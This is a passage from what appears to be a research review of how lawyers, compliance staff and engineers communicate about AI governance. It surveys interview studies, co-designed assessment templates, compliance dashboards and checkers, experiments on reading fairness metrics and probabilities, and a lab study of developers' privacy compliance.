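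AI projects may be particularly prone to this. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners, about half of them machine learning specialists, from 28 organisations. In 13 organisations, engineers built a model first and the product around it later. The people responsible for the product had little power to negotiate, because the model already determined what the product could do. In organisations that started with the product, the data scientists often had no say. One project manager wanted to promise that a system would have no false positives, and a data scientist had to point out that this was impossible.

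Nahar and colleagues didn't report on lawyers, but a lawyer who first sees the system at the release meeting joins later than any of these people. The lawyer may have formal authority to object and still find that nobody has planned for an objection.

In the study, the people who built the models regularly received requirements for accuracy, and often for data security and privacy, which the law or the data's owner usually imposed. Only two reported any requirement about fairness, and nine said fairness was not yet a concern for them. The interviews predate the AI Act, so these figures may well be out of date. Still, participants can hardly have found privacy law easier to understand than fairness, so the more likely reason for the difference is that someone outside the team could insist on privacy.

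### Translation as unpaid work

In most of these companies, some people managed to translate between the professions. One of Horstmann's coordinators regularly asked the people who wrote legal questionnaires what they meant, and found that a ten-word question often turned into five or six simpler ones. Nine of the 30 participants mentioned a colleague who knew about privacy and answered questions for the rest of the team.

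This work takes time, and employers often don't recognise it. A machine learning engineer in the study by Deng and colleagues wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time, after colleagues kept asking the same questions. The company later gave it to all new employees. Keeping it current sometimes took several major revisions in a week. Managers usually overlooked such efforts, and most of the participants' organisations left fairness work out of their annual evaluations. A designer who scheduled a second workshop on the subject had to deal with a data scientist who thought the first had already produced the answer.

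Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, found a similar pattern among 22 people who promoted responsible AI inside technology organisations. Only eight had this work in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight promoted responsible AI whenever it came up in their work. Sixteen of the 22 worked for one company, and all of them described themselves as advocates, so the numbers don't show how common the arrangement is. The findings do suggest that a company whose lawyers rely on one volunteer to understand its engineers risks losing that understanding when the volunteer changes jobs.

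A governance tool could save some of this effort by keeping the translated questions for the next project. But it could also hide the effort further if the dashboard shows only a finished answer, because a manager won't see that somebody spent a week finding out what the question meant.

### Reviewers outside the company

Lawyers and officials who read a company's AI documentation from outside have different difficulties. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy, regulation or advocacy. Six were in the study's legal and regulatory group and 13 were from civil society organisations. Of the 19, 16 were based in the United States. None reviewed AI systems as an employee of the companies concerned.

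In hour-long sessions, participants first described the information they would want about an AI model. They then chose one type of document, such as Google's model cards or Microsoft's "transparency notes", and read a completed example while saying what they thought of it. Kawakami and colleagues grouped their concerns into four barriers that make it harder to protect people from harm:

- The documents put the people whom a system affects in second place. One participant, reading about a face recognition model, complained that the card separated the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen".
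- Companies choose what to show. Participants suspected that they publish documents for their most presentable models and keep back those that most need outside criticism.
- Everyone expects too much of transparency. A company can list serious limitations and sell the product anyway, and one participant worried that readers might stop caring about a harm once they had seen it written down.
- The documents shift responsibility to users. One participant objected that a transparency note told readers to make smart choices, when it should have described the choices the company had made.

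The participants mostly understood the documents but wanted different information, such as who had decided what problem the model should solve and what policy choices lay behind technical decisions. Some thought a thin document could help a company launch a product faster because it "gets the boxes checked", which would be symbolic compliance.

They also blamed lawyers for some of the gaps. They thought a company's legal department discourages staff from recording possible harms, because a written record would show that the company knew about them and might make it liable. If so, clearer communication between engineers and counsel could produce a vaguer model card. But the participants were describing legal departments they didn't work in, and Kawakami and colleagues did not interview the company lawyers.

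The researchers did the study at Microsoft, one of the companies whose documents they showed participants. Some people refused to take part for that reason, so the sample may be missing the harshest critics. The findings also don't apply directly to in-house reviewers, because a compliance officer at the company can ask an engineer for a missing test, while an outside lawyer may have only the published page.

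### Is the gap mainly one of vocabulary?

Ian Oliver discusses the word "reasonable" in *On Finding Reasonable Measures To Bridge the Gap*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. Lawyers use the word all the time, but Oliver writes that it means nothing in software engineering. Until somebody traces "reasonable" to particular lines of code, engineers will ignore such requirements or implement them wrongly, without any bad intent. Buscemi and colleagues, whose robustness example showed the same gap under the AI Act, add that if every company works out its own translation from law to tests, the results will be hard to compare.

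Six of the developers Horstmann interviewed said it helped when somebody clarified a legal requirement, and four said that examples helped. In the study by Deng and colleagues, a data scientist and user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness metrics using situations from their own healthcare products. An interface can supply such definitions and examples. It could also prevent a lawyer from sending "access control" to a developer until the lawyer had filled in who may see which data.

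However, a glossary only works if the original term has a settled meaning. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) includes 15 open-source developers who had consulted legal teams. One found that the consultation clarified the requirements and prevented misinterpretation. Another reported that the legal team "struggles to interpret how to comply with GDPR", which led to a lot of back-and-forth. Lawyers have the same problem with the AI Act, which does not specify test thresholds.

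One episode in the study by Deng and colleagues is harder to explain by differences in vocabulary. A data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, and the company rejected them several times. Then a teammate suggested adding questions about fairness to the privacy impact assessment, a form that every team already had to complete before a launch. After that, nobody had to persuade the teams or make the questions clearer, because the form could hold up a release. Staff from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

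The episode involves only one company and doesn't show whether the teams answered the questions well. But money and priorities come up throughout the interviews. Seven of Horstmann's participants said their companies lacked the resources for privacy work, and one expert said clients found long discussions with privacy professionals too expensive. Eight of the ten experts named fear of fines as a main motive for getting privacy right. A clearer interface might shorten the discussions, but it wouldn't otherwise change companies' resources or motives.

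The same interview answer can often be explained by either misunderstanding or incentives. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) found that practitioners regarded some of the AI Act's requirements as mere administrative overhead, and treats this as a problem of translation. An engineer might change their mind after learning how a requirement protects users. But an engineer who already understands the purpose might still see the paperwork as overhead if their manager rewards only the launch.

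Interviews can't show how much each cause contributes, but they are good for uncovering steps that outsiders would miss, such as the coordinator who rewrites the lawyer's question or the backup that restores deleted data. They also record how people explain a failure, and people tend to blame the other side. The developers in Horstmann's study blamed vague requirements, while some of the experts blamed developers who didn't understand or didn't care. Both groups may have been right, but the researchers recruited participants individually, so they generally couldn't compare two accounts of the same project. *Identifying Practical Challenges in the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2023) also covers both professions, with nine legal and seven technical interviewees, but they worked for organisations as different as an American media conglomerate and an Indian law firm.

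The counts in these studies also don't measure how common a problem is. When six of ten experts mention that developers resent them, the other four may have had the same experience but not thought to bring it up.

On balance, the interviews suggest that incentives and authority largely determine whether engineers and legal staff talk to each other early enough, while vocabulary matters more once they do. Horstmann and colleagues tried a small remedy for vocabulary. When participants kept answering questions about privacy with remarks about security, the interviewers began to define the terms and noticed no effect, but they weren't testing the definitions. To test wording properly, researchers would have to give developers the same requirement in different wordings and inspect the software they built. To test the role of authority, they would have to keep the wording the same and change who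 could stop the release.

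## Design studies: what legal and compliance staff ask of an interface

Interviews can show where communication breaks down, but people often don't know what they want from a tool until they have one in front of them. Some researchers therefore use co-design, in which future users help shape a prototype. Researchers bring a rough version, users point out what is missing or confusing, and the researchers revise it before showing it to the next group. A design probe is a quicker alternative, a mock-up that researchers show people mainly to get them talking about their work.

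### An assessment form for engineers and compliance experts

An AI impact assessment describes what a system is for, whom it might harm and what the company will do about it. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed a template for these reports with staff from a large technology company. Two compliance experts first helped them sort extracts from the AI Act, the international AI management standard ISO 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. Then 14 AI practitioners, most of them researchers, and six compliance experts commented on the template in individual half-hour sessions. The template went through four revisions.

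The compliance experts complained that existing templates overlook people who are affected by a system without using it, and give too little guidance to staff in different jobs. The practitioners agreed that effects on these people mattered but struggled to think of any. The law and the standards refer to harm to individuals, groups, organisations and society, but an engineer who has built a meeting app may not know how it could harm society.

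Bogucka and colleagues therefore reorganized the template's risks using a scheme from Google DeepMind that begins with the technology, because the practitioners found it easier to use. The first group of risks comes from what the system can do, the second from how people interact with it, and the third from its wider effects. For the meeting app, an engineer could start with speech recognition that mishears some accents, go on to a manager who reads too much into an "engagement" figure, and end with employees who no longer speak freely. This order let engineers start from what they knew and still covered the wider effects the experts had asked for.

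The template also gained fields for each risk's likelihood and severity, and sections that a team can leave out if they don't apply. Every report starts with the same five facts about the system: its purpose, its technical capability, its area of use, who runs it and who it affects.

The sessions were individual, so the two groups never had to argue with each other. They came closest to conflict over how to sort the risks, and the practitioners' preference was adopted. A lawyer who needs to know whose rights are at stake, and which rights, now has to gather the answer from three lists. The new headings could also cause confusion. One compliance expert pointed out that "systemic risk" means different things in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, and the template has its own heading for "systemic impact risks".

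To evaluate the template, the team filled it in for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the result with a report in a more conventional format. They rated the new version an average of 3.77 out of 5 for having the information needed for an assessment under the AI Act, and the conventional one 3.2. Both were easy to navigate. The comparison was slightly biased towards the new template, because one of the twelve statements they rated was about benefits and the conventional report had no section on benefits.

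All eight practitioners liked the references to articles of the Act. One said the report had enough information "to convince me" that the app was high-risk. But the evaluators only rated the reports, so the study can't show whether they would have classified the app correctly. One compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was making sure teams had the skills to fill in the form.

### What lawyers want to know first

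Lawyers learn not to give opinions without preparation, which makes it hard to involve them in a lively design workshop. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by emailing eight American health lawyers a short story about a medical AI tool that had gone wrong and asking each for a legal memo, the written analysis a lawyer would normally prepare for a client. They discussed the memos with the lawyers a week or two later, then worked with two other lawyers to turn the answers into flowcharts, diagrams of the people involved and a timeline of precautions.

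In one story, a hospital's translation tool fails to remove private health information before sending a doctor's message to an outside language model. The flowchart for this case begins with whether the hospital requires the doctor to use the tool. If the doctor chose it freely, the doctor is legally expected to have found out more about how it works. The next questions are about the patient's consent and the hospital's contract with the supplier. Without a proper contract, the hospital is legally and financially responsible for the disclosure.

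No benchmark would answer these questions. The lawyers needed only the technical facts that bore on a harm the law recognises. Mansi and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals' contracts include error measures that match such harms, for example by counting translation errors by how badly they could hurt a patient. A translation tool could be 99% accurate overall and still sometimes drop the word "not" from an instruction about medicine.

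The diagram of the people involved showed that patients would most likely sue the doctor, whom they had met, although the hospital chose the tool and wrote the rules for using it. The developer was the hardest to sue. Patients had few options because they would struggle to prove the kind of injury the law requires, and the lawyers mainly advised them to refuse the tool. An interface based only on lawyers' questions would help a hospital manage its liability but leave out harms for which nobody can bring a claim.

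Surodina, Görücü and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See Me*, also found that reviewers wanted facts more than scores. They designed a governance dashboard for a European project that used AI to predict migraines and had no compliance staff. The dashboard linked duties in the AI Act to the team's existing technical and clinical documents. It showed doctors the quality of the data and the factors behind a prediction, such as poor sleep. People responsible for ethics and policy used the dashboard to check which duties were covered, but they had a low opinion of its score-based displays. Surodina and colleagues don't report how many people gave this opinion or what the scores looked like.

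The migraine project was part of a longer programme with 21 health projects, most of them small. In 18 of these organisations, people said that legal and ethical duties were central to decisions about funding, certification or clinical trials, but they didn't know which duties applied at their stage or what evidence would be enough. When the researchers put the requirements on screen at design reviews and planning meetings, teams discussed them more often. The effect soon faded unless the display was closely tied to work that people already had to do. This finding is useful because most design studies end after one session, which is too soon to see interest fade.

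In a survey of 16 health start-ups, nearly all the founders who flatly refused shared governance tools were at an early stage of development, and no founder closer to market refused. A dashboard that displays every duty from the first day may put off early-stage teams, which have the least time for it.

### Showing legal results to engineers

Engineers have trouble with governance screens too. Do, Babbar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Industry Practitioners' Experiences in Generative AI Governance*, showed a design probe to ten people who develop, test or monitor AI models. In the mock-up, a model's "faithfulness" score had fallen below a threshold set by the company's risk and compliance owner. The score measures whether the model's answers agree with its source documents. Many participants didn't recognise metric names like this one and wanted definitions. They also asked which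 model the test had covered, how many prompts it had included, and what to do about a violation.

One participant said of answers that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly harmful, "I'm trying to use my own moral compass." A compliance officer would probably want to know about those cases. The mock-up let users look at individual answers, but participants mainly suggested better explanations and fixes. Do and colleagues didn't report any request for a way to pass a difficult case to legal staff.

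Another approach is to give engineers a legal assessment of their own system. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a compliance checker for small teams without lawyers. The developer fills in a 23-section model card. A language model then compares each section with the articles of up to five laws and policies, skips irrelevant pairs, and rates each of the rest from 0 (compliant) to 5 (critical violation). The developer sees summaries, a heatmap with a coloured square for each pair, and a table of problems with suggested fixes. A full check took under two minutes and cost about three dollars.

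Yang and colleagues hired three lawyers to rate 324 of the same combinations. PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median 94% of the time. But most combinations apparently raised little or no problem, so a checker that never found a violation might have done nearly as well. The rank correlation, which measures how closely PASTA's ordering of the combinations matched the lawyers', was 0.63. PASTA tended to rate serious violations as less serious than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues describe this as caution, but a company that relies on the tool would be safer if it overstated violations instead.

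The test also used the card sections in which PASTA had found the most problems, so it couldn't show what the tool had missed elsewhere. On the other hand, the three lawyers agreed only moderately, so no checker could have matched them all. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and a newer one might do better.

Twelve practitioners then tried PASTA on their own systems. They took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card and rated their ability to spot problems under each law at 4.73 out of 5. They were less sure how to fix the problems (3.91). Seven had said beforehand that they were somewhat familiar with the rules, but five of them had overlooked major obligations that PASTA listed. The tool therefore seems to have taught them at least something about which duties exist.

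Their confidence doesn't prove that they understood the report. In the example that Yang and colleagues use to introduce PASTA, an engineer sees elevated risks under the AI Act and "repeated violations in Articles 6–9". But Article 7 only gives the European Commission the power to change the list of high-risk uses, so a company can't violate it. A lawyer would notice this error at once, but the tool is for people who don't have a lawyer. One participant also said that if PASTA flagged something, they might simply delete it from the documentation, which would make the next report look better without changing the system.

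In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) wrote 22 guidelines, each with an example, and linked them to international standards and a draft of the AI Act. In their tool, a user chooses a role (designer, engineer or manager) and goes through the relevant guidelines as a pack of digital cards. Each card has the question "Has this been done?" and a space to explain how. If the answer is no, the user can choose to follow the guideline later or mark it as inapplicable.

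Fourteen practitioners gave the cards 66 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which about 68 is average. They gave Microsoft's fairness checklist only 44 but considered it relevant for audits and certification. An auditor may well prefer a form that engineers dislike. The cards record only attestations, and the tool has no role for the lawyer or compliance officer who would have to rely on them.

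### Seven design choices and their costs

Nearly all these tools show a summary first and provide detail on demand. In the probe by Do and colleagues, a user could go from an overview to a chart and then to a single conversation. In PASTA, hovering over a square in the heatmap brings up the reasoning behind its score, and one participant used the heatmap to decide what to fix first. Participants took six and a half minutes on average to review a report. But some readers will stop at the summary, which leaves them dependent on the person or language model that wrote it.

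Lawyers have particular reason to worry about summaries, because replacing "shall" with "will" can change a duty. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed 22 legal professionals a prototype that fades a document's less important words without removing them. A reader can skim the dark words and still notice if the software has faded one that matters. The full text takes more space than a summary, so this design would suit a long risk description better than the front page of a dashboard.

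Surodina and colleagues used role-based views for the migraine project, and Constantinides and colleagues sorted their cards by role. However, two people who see different screens may find it harder to discuss the same problem. Several of the researchers who made the cards later designed the impact assessment as a single document for everyone. One practitioner liked it because typical compliance reports have sections that are relevant only to certain experts. A dashboard could offer both role-based and shared views if each user can switch to a colleague's view.

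The main argument for plain-language definitions is that some developers didn't know what "faithfulness" meant. A definition can appear when the user points at the term, so it needs little room on the screen. But somebody has to write it, and everyday wording may lose a distinction that the law makes. The definition of a term such as "systemic risk" should name the law that the term comes from.

Links from duties to evidence let a reviewer click on a legal requirement and open the test or document that supports it. The migraine team could reuse its existing files this way, and the practitioners who read the impact assessment welcomed its references to the Act. These links need constant maintenance. The guideline cards on team diversity and environmental assessment point to Article 69 of the draft Act, which covered voluntary codes of conduct, but the final Act covers those codes in Article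 95 and uses Article 69 for something else. Even a correct link can mislead, because a manager who sees an article number may assume that the law requires the action. A lawyer also still has to judge whether the linked evidence is enough.

Some designs make uncertainty and gaps visible, as VERA does with its coverage figure and its flags for substitute tests. Surodina and colleagues recommend indicators of how complete the evidence is, and the developers' question about how many prompts a test had covered suggests a similar need. But a completeness indicator can easily become another score, which a team can raise by attaching any document. Surodina and colleagues warn against reducing compliance to a single number, yet they also suggest "milestone badges" to impress funders and regulators, which could have the same effect. Managers who want the screen to reassure customers may also dislike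 showing gaps.

The dashboard could name an owner for every open item. None of the 21 health projects had anyone explicitly responsible for responsible AI, and where a company had appointed someone for clinical safety or data security, the role was mostly symbolic. With a named owner, reviewers would know whom to ask, but that person might still lack the time or authority to act, and people change jobs. In the medical drawings, the doctor faces the most legal risk from the translation tool but the hospital has the most power to reduce it, so naming the doctor as owner would assign responsibility to the wrong party.

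The last choice, a place to object, has the least evidence behind it. Surodina and colleagues recommend letting users express disagreement but don't report testing such a feature. It could let users attach a comment to a result, require a specific person to answer it, and record the answer. This would take time, and some lawyers might not put an objection in writing because of the worry about liability that came up in Kawakami and colleagues' interviews. The release should also wait until the objection is answered, because otherwise the objection would have little effect.

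### One hiring model, two views

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants. In a trial, the model selected 90 of 300 women and 140 of 350 men. The lawyer and the engineer could see the same record like this:

| | Lawyer's view | Engineer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the screen | High-risk use under Annex III. One result missing, one claim without evidence, one objection open. | Model version 3.1. One test can't run, two tasks open. |
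| Results for women and men | The model shortlisted 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is below the company's limit of four-fifths of the men's, but with this few applicants the true figure could be on either side of it. The head of HR set the limit. | Ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.93. Links to the test run, data and code. |
| Results by age | None, because the application form has no question about age. Counsel to decide whether the company may ask. | Test can't run without an age field. Waiting for counsel. |
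| Human oversight (Article 14) | The head of recruitment states that a recruiter reads every rejected application. No records support this. | Task: log each case in which a recruiter overrules the model. |
| Objection | Counsel asks whether the model marks people down for career breaks. Release on hold until the engineer answers. | Task: score pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. |

The lawyer's view replaces the interval with a sentence that conveys its meaning, and clicking on the sentence would bring up the numbers. Both views list the same gaps. If the engineer's screen showed "complete" because every available test had run, the lawyer and the engineer would go into the release meeting with different ideas of what was finished.

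The missing age result shows why counsel and the engineer need a shared record. The engineer can't run the test without the data, and counsel might not know that the application form has no question about age. If they used separate systems, each could end up waiting for the other. The row on human oversight also gives the engineer a reason to build the log, which would let counsel replace an attestation with evidence.

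This screen would take a lot of work to maintain because someone would have to write the plain sentences and change them after every test. A language model could draft them, but its drafts could make the result sound more certain than it is.

### Small samples and familiar faces

Few of the people in these studies were lawyers. The developers in the probe study and the practitioners who tried PASTA or the guideline cards did other jobs. The three lawyers in the PASTA study checked its scores but didn't test its interface. The eight health lawyers wrote memos and didn't use a tool. Most of the evidence on what compliance staff think of a screen or form therefore comes from the impact assessment study, whose participants already knew the relevant rules. Many joined through colleagues' recommendations, so they may have had similar views.

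Bogucka and colleagues justify their small groups with research suggesting that the first five users find over 80% of an interface's usability problems. Groups this size may be enough to discover a confusing heading, but they can't establish what lawyers in general need, or whether a bank's counsel and a hospital's counsel would ask for the same things.

Prototypes also make the task easier, because someone has already filled in the report, the links work, and there is no release deadline. All ten participants in the probe study said they were satisfied with the mock-up, but none had used it at work, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they would keep using it.

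People may also be generous towards something they helped to make. They recognise their own suggestions, and they understand the layout better than a newcomer would. Bogucka and colleagues write that they recruited new people for the evaluation. But their tables list eight practitioners who match the first eight co-designers in gender, education, job and years of experience, and are within a year of them in age. Two of the five compliance experts also closely resemble earlier participants. This could be a mistake in the tables. If it isn't, most of the ratings came from people who had already helped design the template.

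The researchers had a stake in the results too. Surodina and colleagues designed the migraine dashboard and then interpreted how the project team used it, partly from informal conversations. Because they were closely involved, they could see that interest faded after a few meetings, which an outsider with a questionnaire would probably have missed. Their involvement also makes it hard to separate the dashboard's effect from that of its designers' presence.

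## Controlled experiments: what people read correctly and what engineers build

A controlled experiment can show whether people read a prototype correctly, which asking for their opinions can't. Researchers compare two or more conditions, such as two versions of a screen, and try to keep everything else the same. Few experiments on governance tools fully manage this, and hardly any include legal or compliance staff.

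### VERA against the raw files

Quériaux and colleagues tested their dashboard, VERA, on staff at BNP Paribas. Each participant first used only the raw result files to answer six questions about a finished model evaluation, then used VERA to answer six matched questions about the same evaluation. The files totaled 119 lines of text, which participants could scroll through and search. On the dashboard, each question linked to the screen that held the answer.

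Ten people finished both parts. They answered 27 of 60 questions correctly from the files and 42 of 60 on the dashboard.

| Question | Correct from raw files | Correct on dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a requirement by how weak its score is | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find a requirement's score and confidence interval | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Trace which benchmarks a result came from | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
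| Count the benchmarks that ran | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Count the results in each band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Ranking and band counting account for 13 of the 15 extra correct answers. Participants using the files had to compare nine scores with the thresholds on their own, whereas VERA had already sorted the scores. This saves a reviewer from making mistakes, but it doesn't mean participants understood the bands any better.

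The same grouping made the benchmarks harder to count. VERA groups them under requirements, while the log lists them line by line. A reviewer checking whether an important test ran needs the plain list, and Quériaux and colleagues recommend keeping it one click away.

Seven of the ten participants did better with VERA, three did equally well and none did worse. If the dashboard made no difference, each of the seven whose results changed would have been equally likely to do better or worse. The chance of all seven changing in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016, the p-value Quériaux and colleagues report. This is the lowest p-value their test can give with seven changes, so even much larger improvements in the same seven participants would not have lowered it. Of the six question types, only band counting showed a significant difference after correcting for six comparisons.

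The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds with VERA, but three participants were slower, and the p-value of 0.064 is above the usual limit of 0.05. Speed and accuracy seemed to improve for different people. The two best readers of the raw files got five of six answers right both times and took roughly half as long with VERA. Two others got no answers right from the files, then two and five right on the dashboard, but one of them needed 20 seconds more per question.

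Nine participants also tried to start a test run with VERA's four-step guide. Five succeeded at the first attempt. Of the other four, two gave up within seconds, one ran out of time after five minutes, and one submitted the address of the wrong page. In the questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the ease of starting a run on their own at 4.11 out of 5 on average, so the bank would have concluded that the guide worked if it had relied on the questionnaire.

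### How far the VERA result can be trusted

Everyone used the raw files first, so by the time they opened the dashboard they had practised on six questions and knew something about the evaluation. Quériaux and colleagues chose this order because it matched the way results reached reviewers at the bank, and they prepared two sets of questions so that nobody would answer the same one twice. Half the participants were supposed to answer the first set with the files, and the other half with the dashboard. But four of the 14 people who started dropped out, and eight of the ten who finished answered the sets in the same order. If the questions they answered on the dashboard were easier, VERA would look better than it is.

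All four dropouts left before reaching the dashboard, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to work with raw files. The links also gave VERA a speed advantage, because they opened a screen that already showed the right requirement.

The comparison doesn't quite match the bank's problem either, because the bank's reviewers used to work from a summary slide, not log files. Comparing VERA with the slide would better show what reviewers gain from it. But the files in the study were short. A full run writes thousands of lines, which would probably have made the raw files much harder to use.

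Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, and eight of them built models. The tenth had a role outside machine learning, answered one in six questions correctly in each condition, and gave up on seven of the twelve questions. That person may have lost interest. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge they have "no positive evidence" from the compliance and risk staff they built the tool for.

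### A letter grade and a gauge

People with less technical experience may misread even a simple score. For *Surfacing AI Explainability in Enterprise Product Visual Design*, Tandon and Wang (2023) interviewed five marketers, five business analysts and five data specialists about a dashboard adapted from business software. The dashboard predicted which customers would cancel a food subscription and showed the model's grade, an "A" in a green circle. Participants had to say which customers should receive a coupon to persuade them to stay.

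Six of the 15 participants didn't recognise the "A" as a grade, and most of those six lived outside the United States. Some of them thought it described the product or the status of the dashboard. When participants learned that it was a grade, four took the green circle to mean that the model made no errors. Four others, three of them data specialists, pointed out that a high grade doesn't mean certainty.

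Participants also had trouble choosing customers. Five were too confused to recommend anyone, and three chose the largest group, although two other groups were more likely to cancel.

Tandon and Wang then redesigned the dashboard with the help of designers, a data scientist and a product manager. They replaced the grade with a score out of 100 on a red-to-green gauge, labelled the chart of customers properly, and added short explanations that appeared when the user pointed at something. Eighteen people tried one of two versions. Sixteen made a recommendation, and all chose the customers most likely to cancel.

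This is some of the best evidence that a clearer screen can help people make better decisions as well as read the screen correctly. But the two rounds had different participants, and too many things changed at once to tell which of them helped. The labels on the customer chart are a more likely cause than the gauge, because participants didn't need to know the model's accuracy to find the customers at highest risk.

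The gauge may even have had a drawback. All 21 people who saw the redesign, including three in a final round of interviews, said they trusted the data, and one marketer now felt able to reassure colleagues who asked about its accuracy. People in the first round had also trusted the output, whether or not they understood it. Since the model always scored well, the study can't show whether a bad score would have made anybody more careful, which would be the most useful thing to know about a gauge like VERA's.

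### Understanding fairness metrics

A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, surveyed members of the American public about such metrics, which they presented as rules for a hiring manager. In the first survey, 147 people learned the rule that the manager must offer jobs to men and women in proportion to their shares of the applicants. They then answered nine questions about it, such as whether the manager could always choose only the best-qualified people, and got 6.2 right on average.

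In a second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly gave each of 349 people one of four rules, this time with diagrams. The average score was 53% after the researchers removed questions that had worked poorly for a particular rule. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so participants could have got many right by guessing.

The hardest rule required the manager to reject the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. Engineers call this equal false negative rates, and it is a common setting in fairness software. Several participants couldn't understand why anyone would reject a qualified applicant. The rule is simpler to state in terms of offers, since rejecting 30% of qualified applicants of each sex means making offers to the other 70%. A dashboard could say that qualified men and women are equally likely to get an offer, although Saha and colleagues didn't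 test whether this wording helps.

Participants in the second survey who felt sure they understood the rule scored no better than the others. Participants who understood it less well tended to dislike it less. The correlation was weak, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints about a metric as proof that people understand and accept it.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built FairAware, a dashboard for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers built biases by age, gender and language into data on 10,000 invented candidates so that they would know which biases were there.

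Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that fared worst. Of the 70, 42 named it correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, often "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. On a separate test of how the metrics and the overall score worked, the median was 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Those who did well on this test were no more likely to find the worst-off group. The dashboard displays the groups' scores side by side, so people could pick out the lowest without knowing what the scores measured.

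The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. The only significant predictor of success was the time people spent on the task, perhaps because careful people take longer. How well participants thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test results (0.26) and more strongly with their existing familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). A company's most confident employee may therefore be a poor choice to interpret its bias report. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that dashboards include short questions to check understanding.

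The FairAware paper shows how easily people can confuse these numbers. It warns that some users may take a high "impact ratio" as a sign of fairness "when it actually indicates the opposite". But FairAware calculates this ratio the same way as the four-fifths rule, so a high ratio is a sign of fairness.

### Lawyers, judges and probabilities

Criminal lawyers and judges regularly interpret probabilities in forensic reports. When researchers gave them fictitious reports, they understood one common measure, the likelihood ratio, quite poorly, and much less well than forensic professionals did. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect left the trace than if somebody else did. Many readers take it to mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left it, which is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If 10,000 other people were each as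 likely as the suspect to have left the trace before this evidence was considered, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that one of them left it.

A compliance officer could make the same mistake with a test for bias. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 AI systems are biased. The test flags nine of these and nine of the 90 unbiased ones. It catches 90% of the biased systems, but only half of the 18 systems it flags are biased.

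Counts like these, which psychologists call natural frequencies, are easier to reason with than percentages. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, they help judges, lawyers and law students understand what a DNA match means. The article also describes a course that taught 160 gynaecologists to translate probabilities into counts. The share who could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer rose from 21% to 87%. The improvement is often smaller. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, counts raised medical students' correct answers from 7% to only 45%.

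A dashboard could easily present test results as counts, but someone would first have to estimate how many of the company's systems are biased, and most companies probably don't know.

Experiments on judges' actual decisions are less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment for only some defendants. The assessments didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, although following the score alone would have been worse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on such tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These results may not carry over to compliance officers, because a bail judge predicts what one person will do, while a compliance officer judges evidence about a system. But they do show that giving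 a legal professional a relevant score isn't enough to improve a decision.

### Thirty developers and three privacy tasks

Whether a product complies also depends on what engineers build after they receive a requirement. The team behind the interviews with privacy experts and developers studied this in a laboratory. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, paid 30 professional developers in Germany €315 each to spend up to five hours on an app for booking doctors' appointments. Three of the tasks raised problems under the GDPR:

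- Delete a user's account at that person's request. The app's backups contained the user's data as well.
- Finish a search function that lets doctors look up past treatments for a disease. Without a filter, every doctor would see every patient's records.
- Write a function that emails advertisements to users. The app had never asked them for consent.

The researchers randomly divided the developers into three groups of ten. The first group's instructions didn't mention privacy. The second group had to make sure its solutions complied with privacy rules. The third group received the same instruction as the second and could also chat with a certified data protection officer.

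| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Compliant attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 of 30 |
| Instruction to comply | 3 | 3 | 6 of 30 |
| Instruction and expert on chat | 7 | 1 | 8 of 30 |

Of the 90 solutions, 79 did not fully comply. The instruction and the chat seem to have helped somewhat, but groups of ten are too small to measure by how much. The group with the chat produced more than twice as many fully compliant solutions as the group with only the instruction, a difference only partly visible in the totals in the last column.

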